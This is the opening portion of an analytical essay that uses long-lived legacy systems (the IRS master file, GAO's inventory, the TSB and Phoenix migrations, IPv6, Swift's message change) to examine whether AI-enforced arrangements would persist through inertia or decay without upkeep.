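# What long-lived legacy software suggests about the durability of AI-enforced arrangements

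## Old software still in service and the question it raises

The Individual Master File is the computer system in which the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps individual taxpayers' accounts. It dates from the 1960s and was still in service in May 2026. Governments, banks and air traffic controllers run many systems of similar age. They keep them because replacement is expensive and risky, but the systems continue to work only because people keep adapting them. This raises the question of whether an arrangement enforced by artificial intelligence (AI), such as a treaty, a legal order or a ruling party's hold on power, would become as hard to remove as an old tax system or would fail once people stopped maintaining it.

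### The tax agency's master file

In a privacy assessment dated 7 May, the IRS (2026) describes the file as a set of batch programs, which process accumulated transactions in one run without user input. They run on an IBM mainframe, a large central computer. Tax submissions arrive electronically and go through a preparatory phase. Each night the programs post the new transactions to taxpayers' accounts, then produce refund and notice data, reports, and files for other systems. The assessment lists more than two dozen connections, including ones to the Census Bureau, the Social Security Administration and a tax lien system that receives one file a week.

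The IRS has been trying to replace these systems for well over a decade, according to *IRS Needs to Complete Modernization Plans and Fully Address Cloud Computing Requirements*, a January 2023 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Shortly before the report, the IRS had suspended two projects essential to the replacement and moved their staff to work it considered more urgent. That left its 2030 target date, announced only the year before, without any basis.

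By 2024 the IRS was testing a new processing engine, but it kept the old one for the coming tax season (Nextgov/FCW, *IRS will stick with legacy processing system for the upcoming tax season*, 2024). The delay could cost up to $70 million, according to a watchdog report cited in Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). Potomac Officers Club's *IRS Puts New Tax Account Data Engine Under Trial* gives fiscal year 2028 as the hoped-for retirement date for the old system. The IRS kept using it even though the commissioner, Danny Werfel, said that retiring the 1960s technology would be "a proud moment" (Nextgov/FCW, *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says*, 2024).

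### The official inventory

The best official evidence that such old systems are not isolated cases comes from GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (July 2025). GAO asked 24 federal agencies to name the three systems they most needed to modernize, and got 69. It then scored each system on 16 attributes, for a maximum of 100 points. It gave up to 10 points for the system's age, up to 10 for the age of its oldest hardware, 10 if it was an officially designated high-value asset, and 5 if it used a programming language the agency itself regarded as legacy. Operating costs, number of users, security weaknesses and the lack of a modernization plan also added points. GAO planned to select about ten systems but selected eleven because of ties.

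| What the system does (agency) | Age in years | Age of oldest hardware | Hardware and software supported | Legacy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contracts (Defense) | 60 | 2 years | Yes | Yes |
| Tax processing (Treasury) | 59 | 1 year | Yes | Yes |
| Clinical and patient administration (Health and Human Services) | 55 | 1 year | Yes | Yes |
| Tax processing (Treasury) | 51 | 6 months | Yes | Yes |
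| Radiation monitoring (Environmental Protection Agency) | 51 | 16 years | No | No |
| Personnel and payroll (Agriculture) | 41 | No dedicated hardware | Yes | Yes |
| Aeronautical information (Transportation) | 31 | 16 years | No | Yes |
| Financial management (Commerce) | 30 | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Biometric information (Homeland Security) | 30 | 13 years | No | No |
| Human resources (Energy) | 25 | 3 years | Yes | Yes |
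| Dams and power plants (Interior) | 23 | 23 years | No | Yes |

Eight of the eleven legacy systems use outdated languages, and four have unsupported hardware or software. Seven run with known security vulnerabilities that only modernization can remove. The eleven together cost about $754 million a year to operate and maintain. GAO asked Congress to consider requiring agencies to plan how to modernize such systems, but as of February 2026 it had recorded no such legislation.

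The eleven systems in the inventory are so old partly because of how GAO picked them. The agencies chose the candidates and supplied the data, and systems got points for age. GAO also writes that the extent of legacy technology in the federal government is unknown. Still, the inventory shows that some very old software does work the government can't easily go without.

The same caution applies to the spending figures. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and agencies typically report spending about 80% of it on operating and maintaining existing systems. For fiscal year 2025 the planned share was 79%, or about $83 billion. But "existing" covers a system that went live last year as well as one from 1965, and the White House budget office does not require agencies to report spending on older and newer systems separately.

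US air traffic control also relies on old systems. In September 2024, GAO found that 105 of the 138 legacy air traffic control systems were unsustainable or potentially unsustainable, and that 58 of those had critical effects on the safety and efficiency of US airspace. Parts had become hard to find, fewer technicians knew the technology, and traffic had grown.

The evidence for banks is weaker because it comes from surveys in which they describe themselves. TechRound's *Are UK Banks Software Codes Outdated* cites a survey of 200 UK banks in which 16% still used software from the 1960s and nearly 40% ran code from the 1970s. In Computer Weekly's *UK banks still run software code written more than 60 years ago*, one respondent described a cash machine network that depends on patched servers running Windows NT, which Microsoft released in 1993.

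### Where the popular COBOL figures come from

Writing on this subject relies heavily on a few statistics about COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language), a programming language from around 1960. Almost all of it repeats that more than 200 billion lines of COBOL are in use and that COBOL handles 95% of cash-machine transactions in the United States, but neither figure is well sourced.

The Stack, a technology news site, treats the figure of 220 billion lines of COBOL as a 2017 Reuters estimate, but Coding Horror's *COBOL*, a blog post from around the language's fiftieth anniversary, already quotes it. Bray's *5,000,000,000 per Year* attributes it to the chief executive of a company that converted old code, who credited the research firm Gartner. Earlier estimates vary. According to the forum post *Remember Cobol?*, a Gartner research director put the count at roughly 180 billion in 2001,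 and the course text *Introduction to COBOL* gives a second-hand Gartner estimate of 240 billion for 1997. The earliest estimate found is about 200 billion, which *Legacy Systems*, a University of Manchester text, credits to McFarland in 1996. The basis for McFarland's figure has not been traced.

In 1995 Gartner projected that repairing the millennium bug would cost $300 billion, at $1 per line. Cobsolete, a website whose author disputes the marketing claims made for COBOL, suggests that later writers turned this into 300 billion lines of code in the world and then multiplied by COBOL's share. This is plausible, but the share he has in mind comes from a 1997 survey, a year too late to explain McFarland's figure.

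Two newer estimates, both from 2021, at least come with a method. Mortimer and Airey's *How much COBOL is really out there?* presents a survey that arrived at 775 to 850 billion lines. The polling firm Vanson Bourne adjusted the answers for respondents' doubts and weighted them by market-size estimates from Micro Focus, a software vendor that sells COBOL modernization and had commissioned the work. TechChannel's *COBOL Survey Results Prove Pervasiveness, Value and a Bright Future* reports that the Open Mainframe Project, an industry group, extrapolated from hundreds of volunteer replies and got 250 billion. The two results differ by a factor of more than three, so neither is very reliable.

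Lines of code are a poor measure of how much software exists. One programmer in *Cobol science and fiction*, a 2010 online discussion, recalled a tool that produced a 15,000-line COBOL program from about 200 lines of input.

The 95% figure has weaker support. Skinner's *Anyone want to hire an old man who knows COBOL?* (2024) shows that it passed from a 2022 journal article into PC Magazine, and Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) repeats it as an estimate. Cobsolete traces it to a 1997 survey of 421 mainframe users by Datapro, which Gartner bought that year. If he is right, the survey found that 95% of the mainframe owners who handled card payments used their mainframes to do so, which is not a share of all transactions. But he is partly guessing, as he suspects that the percentage represents 19 out of 20 banks. A Slashdot comment gives the same account in such similar wording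 that it is hardly independent evidence. The survey itself has not been found, so it is safest to call the figure untraced. Reuters's *Banks scramble to fix old systems as IT cowboys ride into sunset* (2017) gives an estimate that $3 trillion in daily commerce flows through COBOL systems, and the origin of that number is also untraced.

Reuters is more reliable about what the language is used for, listing deposit accounts, check clearing, card networks and mortgage servicing. The question of durability doesn't depend on the big totals.

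### What counts as legacy, and what counts as lasting

The agencies in GAO's inventory do not agree on what a legacy system is. The Department of Defense reserves the term for systems due to retire within three years, so its own 60-year-old contract system, which had no modernization plan and no date for one, does not seem to qualify. An older academic definition, which *Legacy Systems* takes from Brodie and Stonebraker (1995), covers any information system that significantly resists modification. That definition assumes too much, because it makes every legacy system resistant to change. A more useful definition is any software still in use although its technology is outdated or its replacement is overdue, which leaves open how much the software resists change.

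Replacement means moving a service from an old system to a new one, along with its data, connections and users. Upkeep is the work and spending that keep a system running as its surroundings change. It includes repairing faults, but also changing software that has none, such as updating a tax program when Congress changes the law.

In statistics, the hazard rate is the chance that something that has lasted until now will end in the next short period. A person's hazard rate climbs steeply in old age, but a legacy system's could rise or fall as it ages. Of the ten systems on a similar GAO list from 2019, seven had not completed modernization by February 2025, and the hazard rate from then on applies only to those seven.

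An AI-enforced arrangement is a set of rules, or a distribution of power, for which AI systems do the monitoring, make the decisions or impose the penalties. Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world is very likely to last for a very long time, and some writers argue that advanced AI would make it feasible. A 60-year-old tax system is far from lock-in, but it can still show which forces make lock-in more likely and which make it less likely.

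### Code, machine, service and rule

"The system is sixty years old" is ambiguous, because at least four things can persist separately: the code, the machine it runs on, the service it provides and the rule it enforces.

The gap between the age of software and the age of its hardware is clearest in one of the Treasury's two tax systems in the table. The system is 51 years old, but its oldest hardware had been in place for six months, because the Treasury had kept the programs and replaced the computer they ran on. GAO withholds the systems' names, and the master file is probably not one of the two. National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* suggests that it could be a different Treasury system, which was among the 69 candidates but missed the final eleven. At the Interior Department's dams and power plants, by contrast, software and hardware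 are both 23 years old, and vendors support neither.

A service can outlive the code that runs it. If the IRS switches to its new engine successfully, taxpayers will go on getting refunds and notices, and few will notice the change. Potomac Officers Club lists the improvements already made, including a move to Java from COBOL and assembly language, a notation close to a machine's own instructions.

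The rule is the most independent of the four. The duty to file a return comes from sections of the Internal Revenue Code that the IRS cites in its assessment, and it would still apply if every mainframe failed, although collecting the tax would become very hard. The rule can also change while the old code stays. Nextgov/FCW reported that when the IRS acquired new duties over clean energy, it built the transactions on top of the existing files, through a software layer that lets staff read and write them without special training. The long life of the master file is therefore very weak evidence of how long any particular tax provision lasts.

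The rule matters most in an AI-enforced arrangement. A regime's surveillance software could run for a century under governments that used it for quite different ends, long after the original arrangement had ended.

### Two expectations

An AI-enforced arrangement might become entrenched through inertia, persisting because changing it would be more expensive or riskier than keeping it, whether or not anyone prefers it. It might instead decay, losing its function because no one maintains it or because maintenance has become too hard.

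If inertia is the main reason old systems stay in service, owners who want to be rid of a system would start replacements and then postpone or abandon them. A system would become less likely to be retired in any given year as it aged, because more would depend on it. AI-enforced rules would remain in force even after the people who wanted them were gone. For example, a new government that had campaigned against an AI-run system of penalties would leave it running after finding that courts and payment systems relied on it.

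If the decay account is right, a system should stop working soon after it loses its funding or its specialists, and its hazard rate should rise with age as parts and skills disappear. A rule might formally remain in effect while more of its cases went unprocessed. Opponents of an AI-enforced arrangement would then not need to repeal it, because they could stop paying for it and wait for enforcement to fail.

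The master file fits both expectations. The IRS has tried for years to replace it without success, which looks like inertia. But the IRS also has staff and contractors with the access to change it, as one would expect if the file would otherwise decay. The two expectations can't be told apart by studying an old system under steady upkeep, or an inventory like GAO's, which lists only surviving systems and omits every system that an agency retired after ten years. The cases that could distinguish them are those where upkeep stopped and nobody built a replacement, and those where upkeep was plentiful but the system, or the rule it enforced, disappeared anyway.

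## Why old systems are kept: the cost and risk of replacing them

If inertia keeps old software in service, it should show up in the choices of the people who own it.

### The steps of a replacement

Suppose a bank wants to replace the software that keeps its customers' accounts. It has to find out what the old system does, build or buy a new one that does the same work, move the data, run both systems side by side for a while, and switch over.

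Finding out what the old system does is often the hardest part of replacing it. Nordqvist (2026), in *COBOL still runs critical business systems*, points out that such software may contain thousands of rules for exceptions, calculations and links to other systems, some of which may exist in full only in the code and the records it has processed. A written specification, if one survives, describes what the designers intended, but users depend on what the system actually does, including behaviour nobody planned. For example, a program may always have written its nightly file in order of account number because the first programmer happened to store the records that way. Thirty years later, another company's fraud-checking program relies on that order, though nobody promised it. A new system that writes the records in a different order would meet its specification and still break the fraud checks.

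Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer, observed that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever the documentation promises. Software engineers call this Hyrum's law. The system's owner can't find these dependencies just by asking users, because they often don't know what they depend on.

The owner can rebuild the system by translating the old code, writing new code or buying a commercial package. A literal translation keeps the undocumented behavior, but also the design that made the old system hard to change. With a package, the owner must either customize the software to fit the existing rules or simplify the rules to fit the software. The Canadian government is struggling with this choice as it moves its payroll to the Dayforce package. Canadian HR Reporter's *From Phoenix to Dayforce* quotes the auditor general as saying that the government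 should have learned to simplify its pay rules before launching a new system. Simplification has been slow, so the government is paying for customization instead, including three special applications that will cost about C$4 million a year, according to Global News' *Progress on Phoenix pay system backlog is ‘limited,’ auditor general finds* (2026).

Moving data to a new system can carry old errors into it. Canada's existing pay system, Phoenix, had a backlog of more than 233,000 transactions in September 2025, affecting at least 133,000 employees, and the auditor general warned that errors in the backlog could carry over into its replacement, Dayforce (The Canadian Press' *Phoenix backlog needs to be cleared to avoid errors in new system* (2026)).

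The best check on a new system is to give it the same transactions as the old one and compare the results. Running both means paying for two systems and making every rule change twice. Canada shortened the schedule for its move to Dayforce by about three years, partly to avoid the complexity and cost of running two pay systems, but Global News reports that this left much less time to clear the backlog.

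Being able to go back to the old system matters a lot during a switchover. Once the new system has processed a day of payments, the old one's records are out of date. Going back then means transferring the new data to the old system, which usually requires software that nobody has written.

An owner can avoid much of this by keeping the old core and building new services around it, as the IRS did with its clean energy transactions. Nordqvist thinks this is more realistic for many organizations. But they still need staff who understand both the old platform and the new services, and each new service adds another dependency on the old core.

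### A worked example

Suppose the old system costs £20 million a year to run and a new one would cost £12 million. Switching costs £100 million and has a 20% chance of failing, which would cost a further £300 million. The owner discounts the future at 5% a year, so it treats £105 next year as worth £100 now.

The new system saves £8 million a year. If that saving continues forever, its present value is the annual amount divided by the discount rate:

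£8 million ÷ 0.05 = £160 million

The expected cost is the conversion cost plus the chance of failure times the cost of failure:

£100 million + (0.20 × £300 million) = £160 million

The owner is therefore indifferent. It could cut its running costs by 40%, permanently, and it would still have no financial reason to act.

The example makes several simplifications. It assumes that the owner pays for conversion at once, that the savings start immediately and never end, and that a failed switch costs a fixed sum, after which the new system works as planned. It also assumes that the old system's running costs stay flat and that the new system brings no benefits besides lower costs. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results, rounded to the nearest million:

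| Assumption | Value of saving (£m) | Expected cost (£m) | Net gain (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| New system lasts only 25 years | 113 | 160 | −47 |
| Conversion takes five years, with its cost spread evenly | 125 | 134 | −8 |
| A failed switch also means no saving | 128 | 160 | −32 |
| Conversion costs twice as much | 160 | 260 | −100 |
| Chance of failure is 10% | 160 | 130 | 30 |
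| Old system's running cost rises 1% a year | 260 | 160 | 100 |

Most of the more realistic assumptions make replacement look worse. But replacement becomes clearly worthwhile if the old system's upkeep gets just 1% more expensive each year. So this kind of inertia lasts only as long as upkeep stays affordable.

The example also assumes that the owner cares only about the average outcome. A £300 million loss could ruin a small bank, and the manager who approved the switch could lose their job over it. An owner facing these risks would want a substantial expected gain before switching.

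### The value of waiting

An owner who doesn't replace a system this year can usually reconsider next year. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that when an investment is hard to reverse, has an uncertain payoff and can be postponed, investing now means giving up the chance to decide later with better information. That chance has value, so the investment should go ahead now only if its expected gain is larger than the value of waiting.

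Suppose the owner in the example will learn within a year whether the chance of failure is 10% or 30%, and considers the two equally likely. Switching today still has an expected gain of zero. If the owner waits and the chance turns out to be 10%, replacement brings a net gain of £30 million. If it turns out to be 30%, replacement would lose £30 million, so the owner keeps the old system and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth half of £30 million, discounted by one year, or about £14 million. The new system would have to save about £9.4 million a year, instead of £8 million, to make switching today the better choice.

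This argument only works if the owner learns something by waiting. In *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1993), Pindyck distinguishes two sources of uncertainty about cost. The first is possible changes in outside prices, which an investor can learn about by waiting. The second is the difficulty of the work itself, which the investor discovers only by starting it. Much of the uncertainty about a legacy system is of the second kind, because finding its undocumented rules requires reading the code. The theory therefore supports starting with a study or a small pilot and postponing the full switch, but gives much less support to doing nothing.

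An owner can wait for better tools. If the owner expected AI coding tools to cut the conversion cost from £100 million to £70 million within two years, waiting would be worth about £27 million today. But the same reasoning may apply again two years later.

The IRS seems to have reasoned partly in this way. In March 2025 a senior technology official said the agency was taking a "strategic pause" in its modernization investments to re-evaluate its approach in light of new AI technologies, according to Reuters' *US IRS pauses modernization investments to evaluate AI technology* (2025). GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) gives the broader reason that the IRS was re-evaluating its investments and priorities. In June the agency showed GAO an early draft of a framework with nine initiatives, which it intended to pursue instead of the 23 modernization programs it had been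 running, but it did not detail how it would carry out the initiatives. Officials also said that new strategic plans would follow the current administration's priorities, so the change of government probably explains at least part of the pause.

One of the 23 programs was the replacement of the Individual Master File. The IRS began it in 2009 and had spent $2 billion on it by September 2024. An earlier milestone, for replacing some of the file's functions, slipped by nine years, from 2014 to 2023.

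Bad planning does not obviously explain the pause. GAO found that the master file program had a complete plan, with milestones, a description of the work and steps for retiring the old system. Across all programs, the IRS reported delivering 181 of 190 projects on time in fiscal year 2024. It spent 21% less than planned on the master file program that year, partly because of contract changes and unused labor, but told GAO that this had not harmed the overall schedule.

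Delay also costs money. The watchdog estimated that postponing the new tax engine by one filing season would cost up to $70 million. A half-finished replacement can also lose value during a pause, because Congress keeps changing the tax law and the unfinished system has to catch up. GAO urged the IRS to consider how much of the completed work it could still use, and the IRS said it was doing so. Some of the paused technology work has since resumed, including call center modernization, while the agency has given other online improvements lower priority, according to FedScoop.

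### Two switches that failed

TSB, a British retail bank, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds' computer systems. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) explains why the UK bank supervisor fined TSB. According to the notice, the rented platform was stable and resilient, and TSB could have stayed on it until 2024 or left with a copy run by a different supplier.

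The Spanish bank Sabadell bid to take over TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a British version of Sabadell's own platform. TSB was paying Lloyds £200 million a year and hoped to save about £160 million of that, according to The Register's *Terribly Sorry Bank reports 165% drop in profits to a pre-tax loss* (2019).

TSB moved most of its operations over one weekend in April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking then failed, and technology problems affected all 550 branches. TSB fixed some of the worst problems within three days, but others continued for months.

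The Prudential Regulation Authority blamed failures of planning, testing and oversight. TSB had set a target date of November 2017 and planned backward from it. The bank later acknowledged that it had chosen this date based on "very little information". When it missed the date, it publicly promised to switch in early 2018. Its board approved a new plan almost a month after that promise. Slaughter and May, a law firm that reviewed the failure, said the board should have asked why TSB expected to be ready only four months late when some parts of the work were as much as seven months behind (BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*).

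TSB's new platform used two data centers at the same time, so that important services would continue if one failed. TSB had planned to test them together, but in the final weeks its technology staff accepted a supplier's proposal to test only one. They made the decision informally and didn't document it. After the switch, errors in how the two centers worked together caused customers' online sessions to fail.

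TSB also could not reverse its move off the Lloyds platform. The project involved 70 outside suppliers and 1,400 people, yet Slaughter and May found that TSB had not properly considered whether to move nearly everything at once, as Tech Monitor reports.

TSB (2019) put its post-migration costs for 2018 at £330.2 million. It spent £125.2 million on compensating customers and correcting their problems, and £122.4 million on extra staff and advice to repair the systems. Fraud and operational losses came to £49.1 million, and waived fees and other lost income to £33.5 million. The bank provisionally recovered £153 million from its supplier, Sabis, but both companies belonged to Sabadell, so the recovery mostly shifted the loss within the group. About 80,000 customers moved their accounts from TSB that year, compared with 50,000 the year before. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million,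 according to the Bank of England.

Leaving Lloyds was not clearly a mistake, though there is much stronger evidence that TSB handled the switch badly. If TSB had received the full £160 million saving every year until the contract ended in 2024, the savings would have been worth roughly £800 million in 2018, at a 5% discount rate. The post-migration costs, the fines and the £417.3 million that TSB spent on preparation in 2018 add up to almost exactly the same amount. This comparison is crude. It omits earlier preparation costs and lost customers, but it also omits £318.3 million of migration-related income that TSB received from Lloyds. TSB also couldn't have stayed with Lloyds permanently.

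The manager's risks were different from the bank's. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) imposed a personal fine of £81,620 on Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer. A manager who keeps an old system for another year without an outage faces no such penalty, and may have changed jobs before the system causes trouble. Managers therefore have a reason to delay even when replacement would be good for the organization.

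Canada's Phoenix pay system went wrong after the government responded to a rising conversion cost by cutting the work. The government began the project in 2009 to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees. It budgeted C$310 million, half of it for the new software, and expected to save C$70 million a year. *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, describes how the project failed.

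In 2012 IBM, the main contractor, said that the software would cost C$274 million to build and implement, but only C$155 million had been approved. Instead of asking for more money, the executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, including processing retroactive pay, and planned to add them after every department had switched. They also shortened the gap between the first and second groups of departments switching from seven months to two.

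In June 2015 the executives canceled a pilot with a single department because the system had major defects and there was no time to reschedule the pilot without delaying the launch. Those defects were a good reason to hold the pilot, which was the government's best chance to learn about the remaining risk while a failure would affect only one department. When auditors later examined 111 of the 984 functions listed for the launch, 30 were missing. Of the other 81, 20% had failed their tests and nobody had retested them.

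Phoenix, the Canadian government's pay system, went live in stages in February and April 2016. A year later, about half of employees had errors in a paycheck, and by June 2017 the government owed or was owed more than C$520 million because of pay errors. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada concluded that Phoenix had so far been less efficient and more costly than the system it replaced.

The government couldn't easily return to the old arrangement, because much of the planned saving came from replacing about 1,200 pay advisor positions with 550 at a new central office. According to PIPSC (2026), a union representing many of the affected employees, the people who could have fixed the problems were already gone. The auditor general blamed project management. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Health Check on the Human Resources and Pay Feasibility Project* (2026) says that independent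 reviews traced the problems to business processes instead of technology. The department ran the Phoenix project, so it isn't neutral, but neither its account nor the auditor general's treats the programming as the main difficulty.

Phoenix was expected to save C$70 million a year permanently, which at a 5% discount rate is worth C$1.4 billion, more than four times the project's budget. But the union PIPSC says the government has spent nearly C$5 billion responding to Phoenix's failures since 2017. At that cost, a failure chance of about 22% would cancel the expected gain. The union has an interest in a high figure, but even half of it would exceed the value of all the expected savings.

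Replacing Phoenix will take longer than Phoenix itself took. The government committed to replacing it in 2018, and all departments are due to be using the new system, Dayforce, by March 2031. By then the government will have kept Phoenix for about fifteen years, despite badly wanting to remove it. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2026) does not expect the planning phase to end until June 2027. The cost estimate is above C$4.2 billion, and The Canadian Press reports that the preliminary estimates left out what departments will spend on their own transitions.

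### Replacing everything at once or in stages

TSB and Phoenix are well known because they went so badly, so they don't show how often replacements fail. GAO's follow-up on ten critical US systems is somewhat better evidence, because GAO chose the systems in 2019, before anyone knew the outcome. FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems* (2025) reports that three modernizations were complete, at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense. Of the agencies that had not finished, Health and Human Services set a completion date a decade away, and Homeland Security had no date. GAO had selected difficult systems, and the unfinished projects had not necessarily failed, but six years was too short to complete most of them. GAO notes that when a modernization fails, the old system has to stay in service longer.

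One such failure was the Advanced Automation System, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began in the 1980s to replace the computers, displays and software that air traffic controllers used across the country. IBM won the main contract in 1988. The FAA kept changing its requirements, and it demanded that the most critical parts be out of service for no more than a few seconds a year. By 1994 the projected cost had risen from about $2.5 billion to more than $7 billion and the schedule had slipped by years, so the FAA canceled parts of the program and restructured the rest. It had spent about $2.6 billion, of which $1.5 billion was wasted, according to a widely repeated estimate.

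The FAA then replaced the equipment in pieces. It installed new displays in the centers that handle high-altitude traffic and kept the old central computers behind them. It replaced those computers much later with a system called ERAM, which it finished installing in 2015, more than four years late. This approach was slow and still expensive, but controllers kept working throughout.

In May 2025 the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, announced a much faster program to build a new air traffic control system by the end of 2028. Congress provided $12.5 billion that July, and the department said it would need roughly $20 billion more. In December the FAA chose Peraton, a technology contractor, to manage the work, and in January 2026 it selected RTX and Indra to supply up to 612 radars. Much of the work is replacing radars, radios and copper telephone lines, which the FAA can do site by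 site. The common software platform planned for controllers is more likely to fail the way the Advanced Automation System did. The target date is still more than two years away, so the program isn't yet evidence for either side, though TSB's experience is a reason to be suspicious of dates chosen in advance.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia did succeed in replacing its core banking software. It began in 2008, using a package from SAP with Accenture as its main partner, and planned to spend A$580 million over four years. It moved its products in stages so that it could correct problems with one group of accounts before moving the next. The work took about five years and cost around A$1.1 billion, but customers got accounts that updated in real time, and the bank no longer depended on its old core for everyday retail banking.

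Part of the extra money paid for a wider scope. When costs grew, the Commonwealth Bank spent more, whereas the managers of Phoenix removed functions. The bank could afford to spend more because it was earning billions of dollars a year. An owner with the finances of the worked example could not, because a doubled conversion cost would leave it £100 million worse off.

Moving in stages helps even if it doesn't reduce the expected cost of failure. Suppose the owner in the example splits the switch into ten equal parts, each with a 20% chance of a failure that costs £30 million. The expected cost is still £60 million, but the owner can stop after an early failure, or fix the cause before moving the next part, and no single loss is large enough to ruin it. However, the owner has to run both systems for longer and keep their records consistent. This is probably why owners under financial pressure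 are drawn to a single switch, even though they can least afford a failure.

### When many owners have to move together

The owners discussed so far could switch off an old system once its replacement worked, but the owner of a system that is part of shared infrastructure can't, because others still use the old version to communicate with it.

In the worked example, running both systems costs £32 million a year. An owner that has to wait for its partners to switch pays £12 million a year more than it did before, when it had expected to pay £8 million less. If the partners take five years, the overlap costs the owner about £87 million in present value. The owner and its partners would therefore each rather move last.

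An industry can stay with an old standard even when all its members would be better off with a new one, because none of them can be sure that the others will follow. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner called this excess inertia in a 1985 article on technical standards. A shared system can therefore last even if each owner's own system would be cheap to replace.

The internet's move from IPv4 to IPv6 is a good example. These protocols set the format of the numerical addresses that computers use to find each other. IPv4 allows about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for the devices now online. IPv6, first specified in 1995, has a practically unlimited supply. But a device that uses only IPv6 can't communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4. So a network that adopts IPv6 must keep supporting IPv4 or pay for translation between the two, and it gets few benefits until most other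 networks have moved.

Network operators also coped with the shortage by letting many devices share one public address, and organizations with spare addresses sold them. The central pool of unassigned IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011, but the internet kept working. By late 2025, thirty years after IPv6 was first specified, between 45% and 50% of Google's users reached it over IPv6, depending on the day. Even this overstates IPv4's decline, because most of those users still need a way to reach services that only have IPv4 addresses.

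IPv6 adoption has been fastest where one company could decide for many users and had its own reason to adopt it. Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile operator that launched in 2016, had no existing customers to move and built its network around IPv6 from the start, because it had hundreds of millions of phones to connect and far too few IPv4 addresses.

Banks changed the format of their international payment messages much faster. Swift, a cooperative owned by its member banks, carries payment instructions among more than 11,000 institutions. Its older message types left little room for structured information about who was paying whom and why. In 2018 Swift decided to move cross-border payments to ISO 20022, a format that holds more of this information and had been a standard since 2004. It planned to let banks use either format for these payments from November 2021 to November 2025. The start slipped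 to March 2023, but Swift kept the end date and stopped letting banks choose freely between the formats on 22 November 2025.

The most important difference was probably that Swift could set and enforce a deadline. It runs the network, its members have contracts with it, and it can reject a message or charge extra for it. No organization has that authority over the internet. A credible deadline also removes the problem Farrell and Saloner described, because each bank knows that the others will have to move too.

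Central banks added to the pressure. The eurozone's system for large payments switched to the new format over one weekend in March 2023, and the US Federal Reserve's Fedwire service followed in July 2025. A large bank therefore had to build support for the format regardless of Swift's timetable.

Swift also translated messages during the overlap, so a bank could send the new format before all its partners could read it. This made the move easier, but translation alone can't explain the speed, since the internet also has translators between IPv4 and IPv6. Network operators, unlike banks, could keep using the workarounds indefinitely.

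The comparison is limited because changing a message format is a smaller task than changing how every device on the internet gets its address, and the banking industry took 14 years after the standard was published to schedule the move. The deadline was also flexible, because Swift kept a service to convert common payment instructions that late banks still sent in the old format, and announced charges for using it.

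If several states each ran part of the monitoring for an AI-enforced treaty, none of them could retire its old system until the others accepted reports from the new one. The shared system might then stay in use even if every government wanted to replace it. A treaty body with the power to set an end date for the old system would make replacement much easier, but that body would also be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to change the arrangement.

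Even when a deadline is met, only the parts of a system it covers have to change. Many banks met Swift's deadline for adopting a new message format by placing a converter in front of their existing payment software, so their messages now go out in the new format while the old code still runs.

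## What software needs in order to keep working

Banks' old payment software could no longer send payments abroad without the converters that the banks placed in front of it. Much software fails in this way even though its code has not changed.

Stored code doesn't wear out, but a program can still stop being useful. David Parnas makes this point in *Software Aging* (1994), a lecture to software engineers. He imagines a colleague objecting that software is mathematics, so a program that is correct today will still be correct in 100 years. Parnas replies that this is true but not really relevant. The first product he built, in 1960, would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but nobody would use it.

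Lehman and Ramil, in *Evolution in Software and Related Areas*, explain that every program contains assumptions about the world, many of which nobody wrote down, and that the program becomes less useful as they stop being true. Upkeep consists largely of updating these assumptions. Eick, Graves and colleagues (1999), in *Does Code Decay?*, give an example from the software of a telephone switch, whose designers had assumed that each subscriber's phone stayed in one place. The assumption was harmless until telephone companies wanted to serve mobile phones that moved between cell sites.

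### How unchanged code stops working

A new law can make a correct program wrong. In 2005 the US Congress extended daylight saving time, starting in 2007. Any device with the old dates built in showed the wrong time for about a month each year unless someone updated it.

Hardware and suppliers disappear too. The train control system that San Francisco installed on its light rail network in 1998 was still loading its software from 5¼-inch floppy disks each morning in 2024, when the city signed a contract to replace it. The software could have kept controlling trains indefinitely, but the disks, the drives and the people who can repair them become scarcer every year.

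Some software includes an expiry date. A digital certificate is a small file that lets one computer check another's identity, and it expires so that a thief can't use a stolen one forever. On 6 December 2018, certificates expired in software that Ericsson had supplied to mobile operators in several countries. In Britain, more than 30 million people who relied on O2's network lost mobile data for most of a day, although no equipment had broken. The maximum life of a new website certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and browser makers and certificate issuers have agreed to cut it to 47 days in 2029. An abandoned website will then lose its valid certificate within seven weeks, unless an automatic renewal program is still running.

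Old code can also become dangerous when people learn of a flaw in it. The flaw behind the WannaCry attack of May 2017 had been in Microsoft Windows for years. Microsoft released a patch for supported versions in March, and a group of hackers published a tool to exploit the flaw in April. The attack disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Their unpatched machines were running the same code that had caused them no trouble a year earlier.

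Other faults build up while a program runs. Parnas describes programs that reserve memory and fail to release it, so that the computer gradually slows down. He compares this to kidney failure and doesn't count it as aging, because a cleanup can cure it completely. A counter that runs out is a similar problem. In 2015 the FAA ordered airlines to switch off the power on their Boeing 787s periodically, because a counter in the generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and shut the generators down. The figure fits a counter that measures hundredths of a second and can't go above 2³¹:

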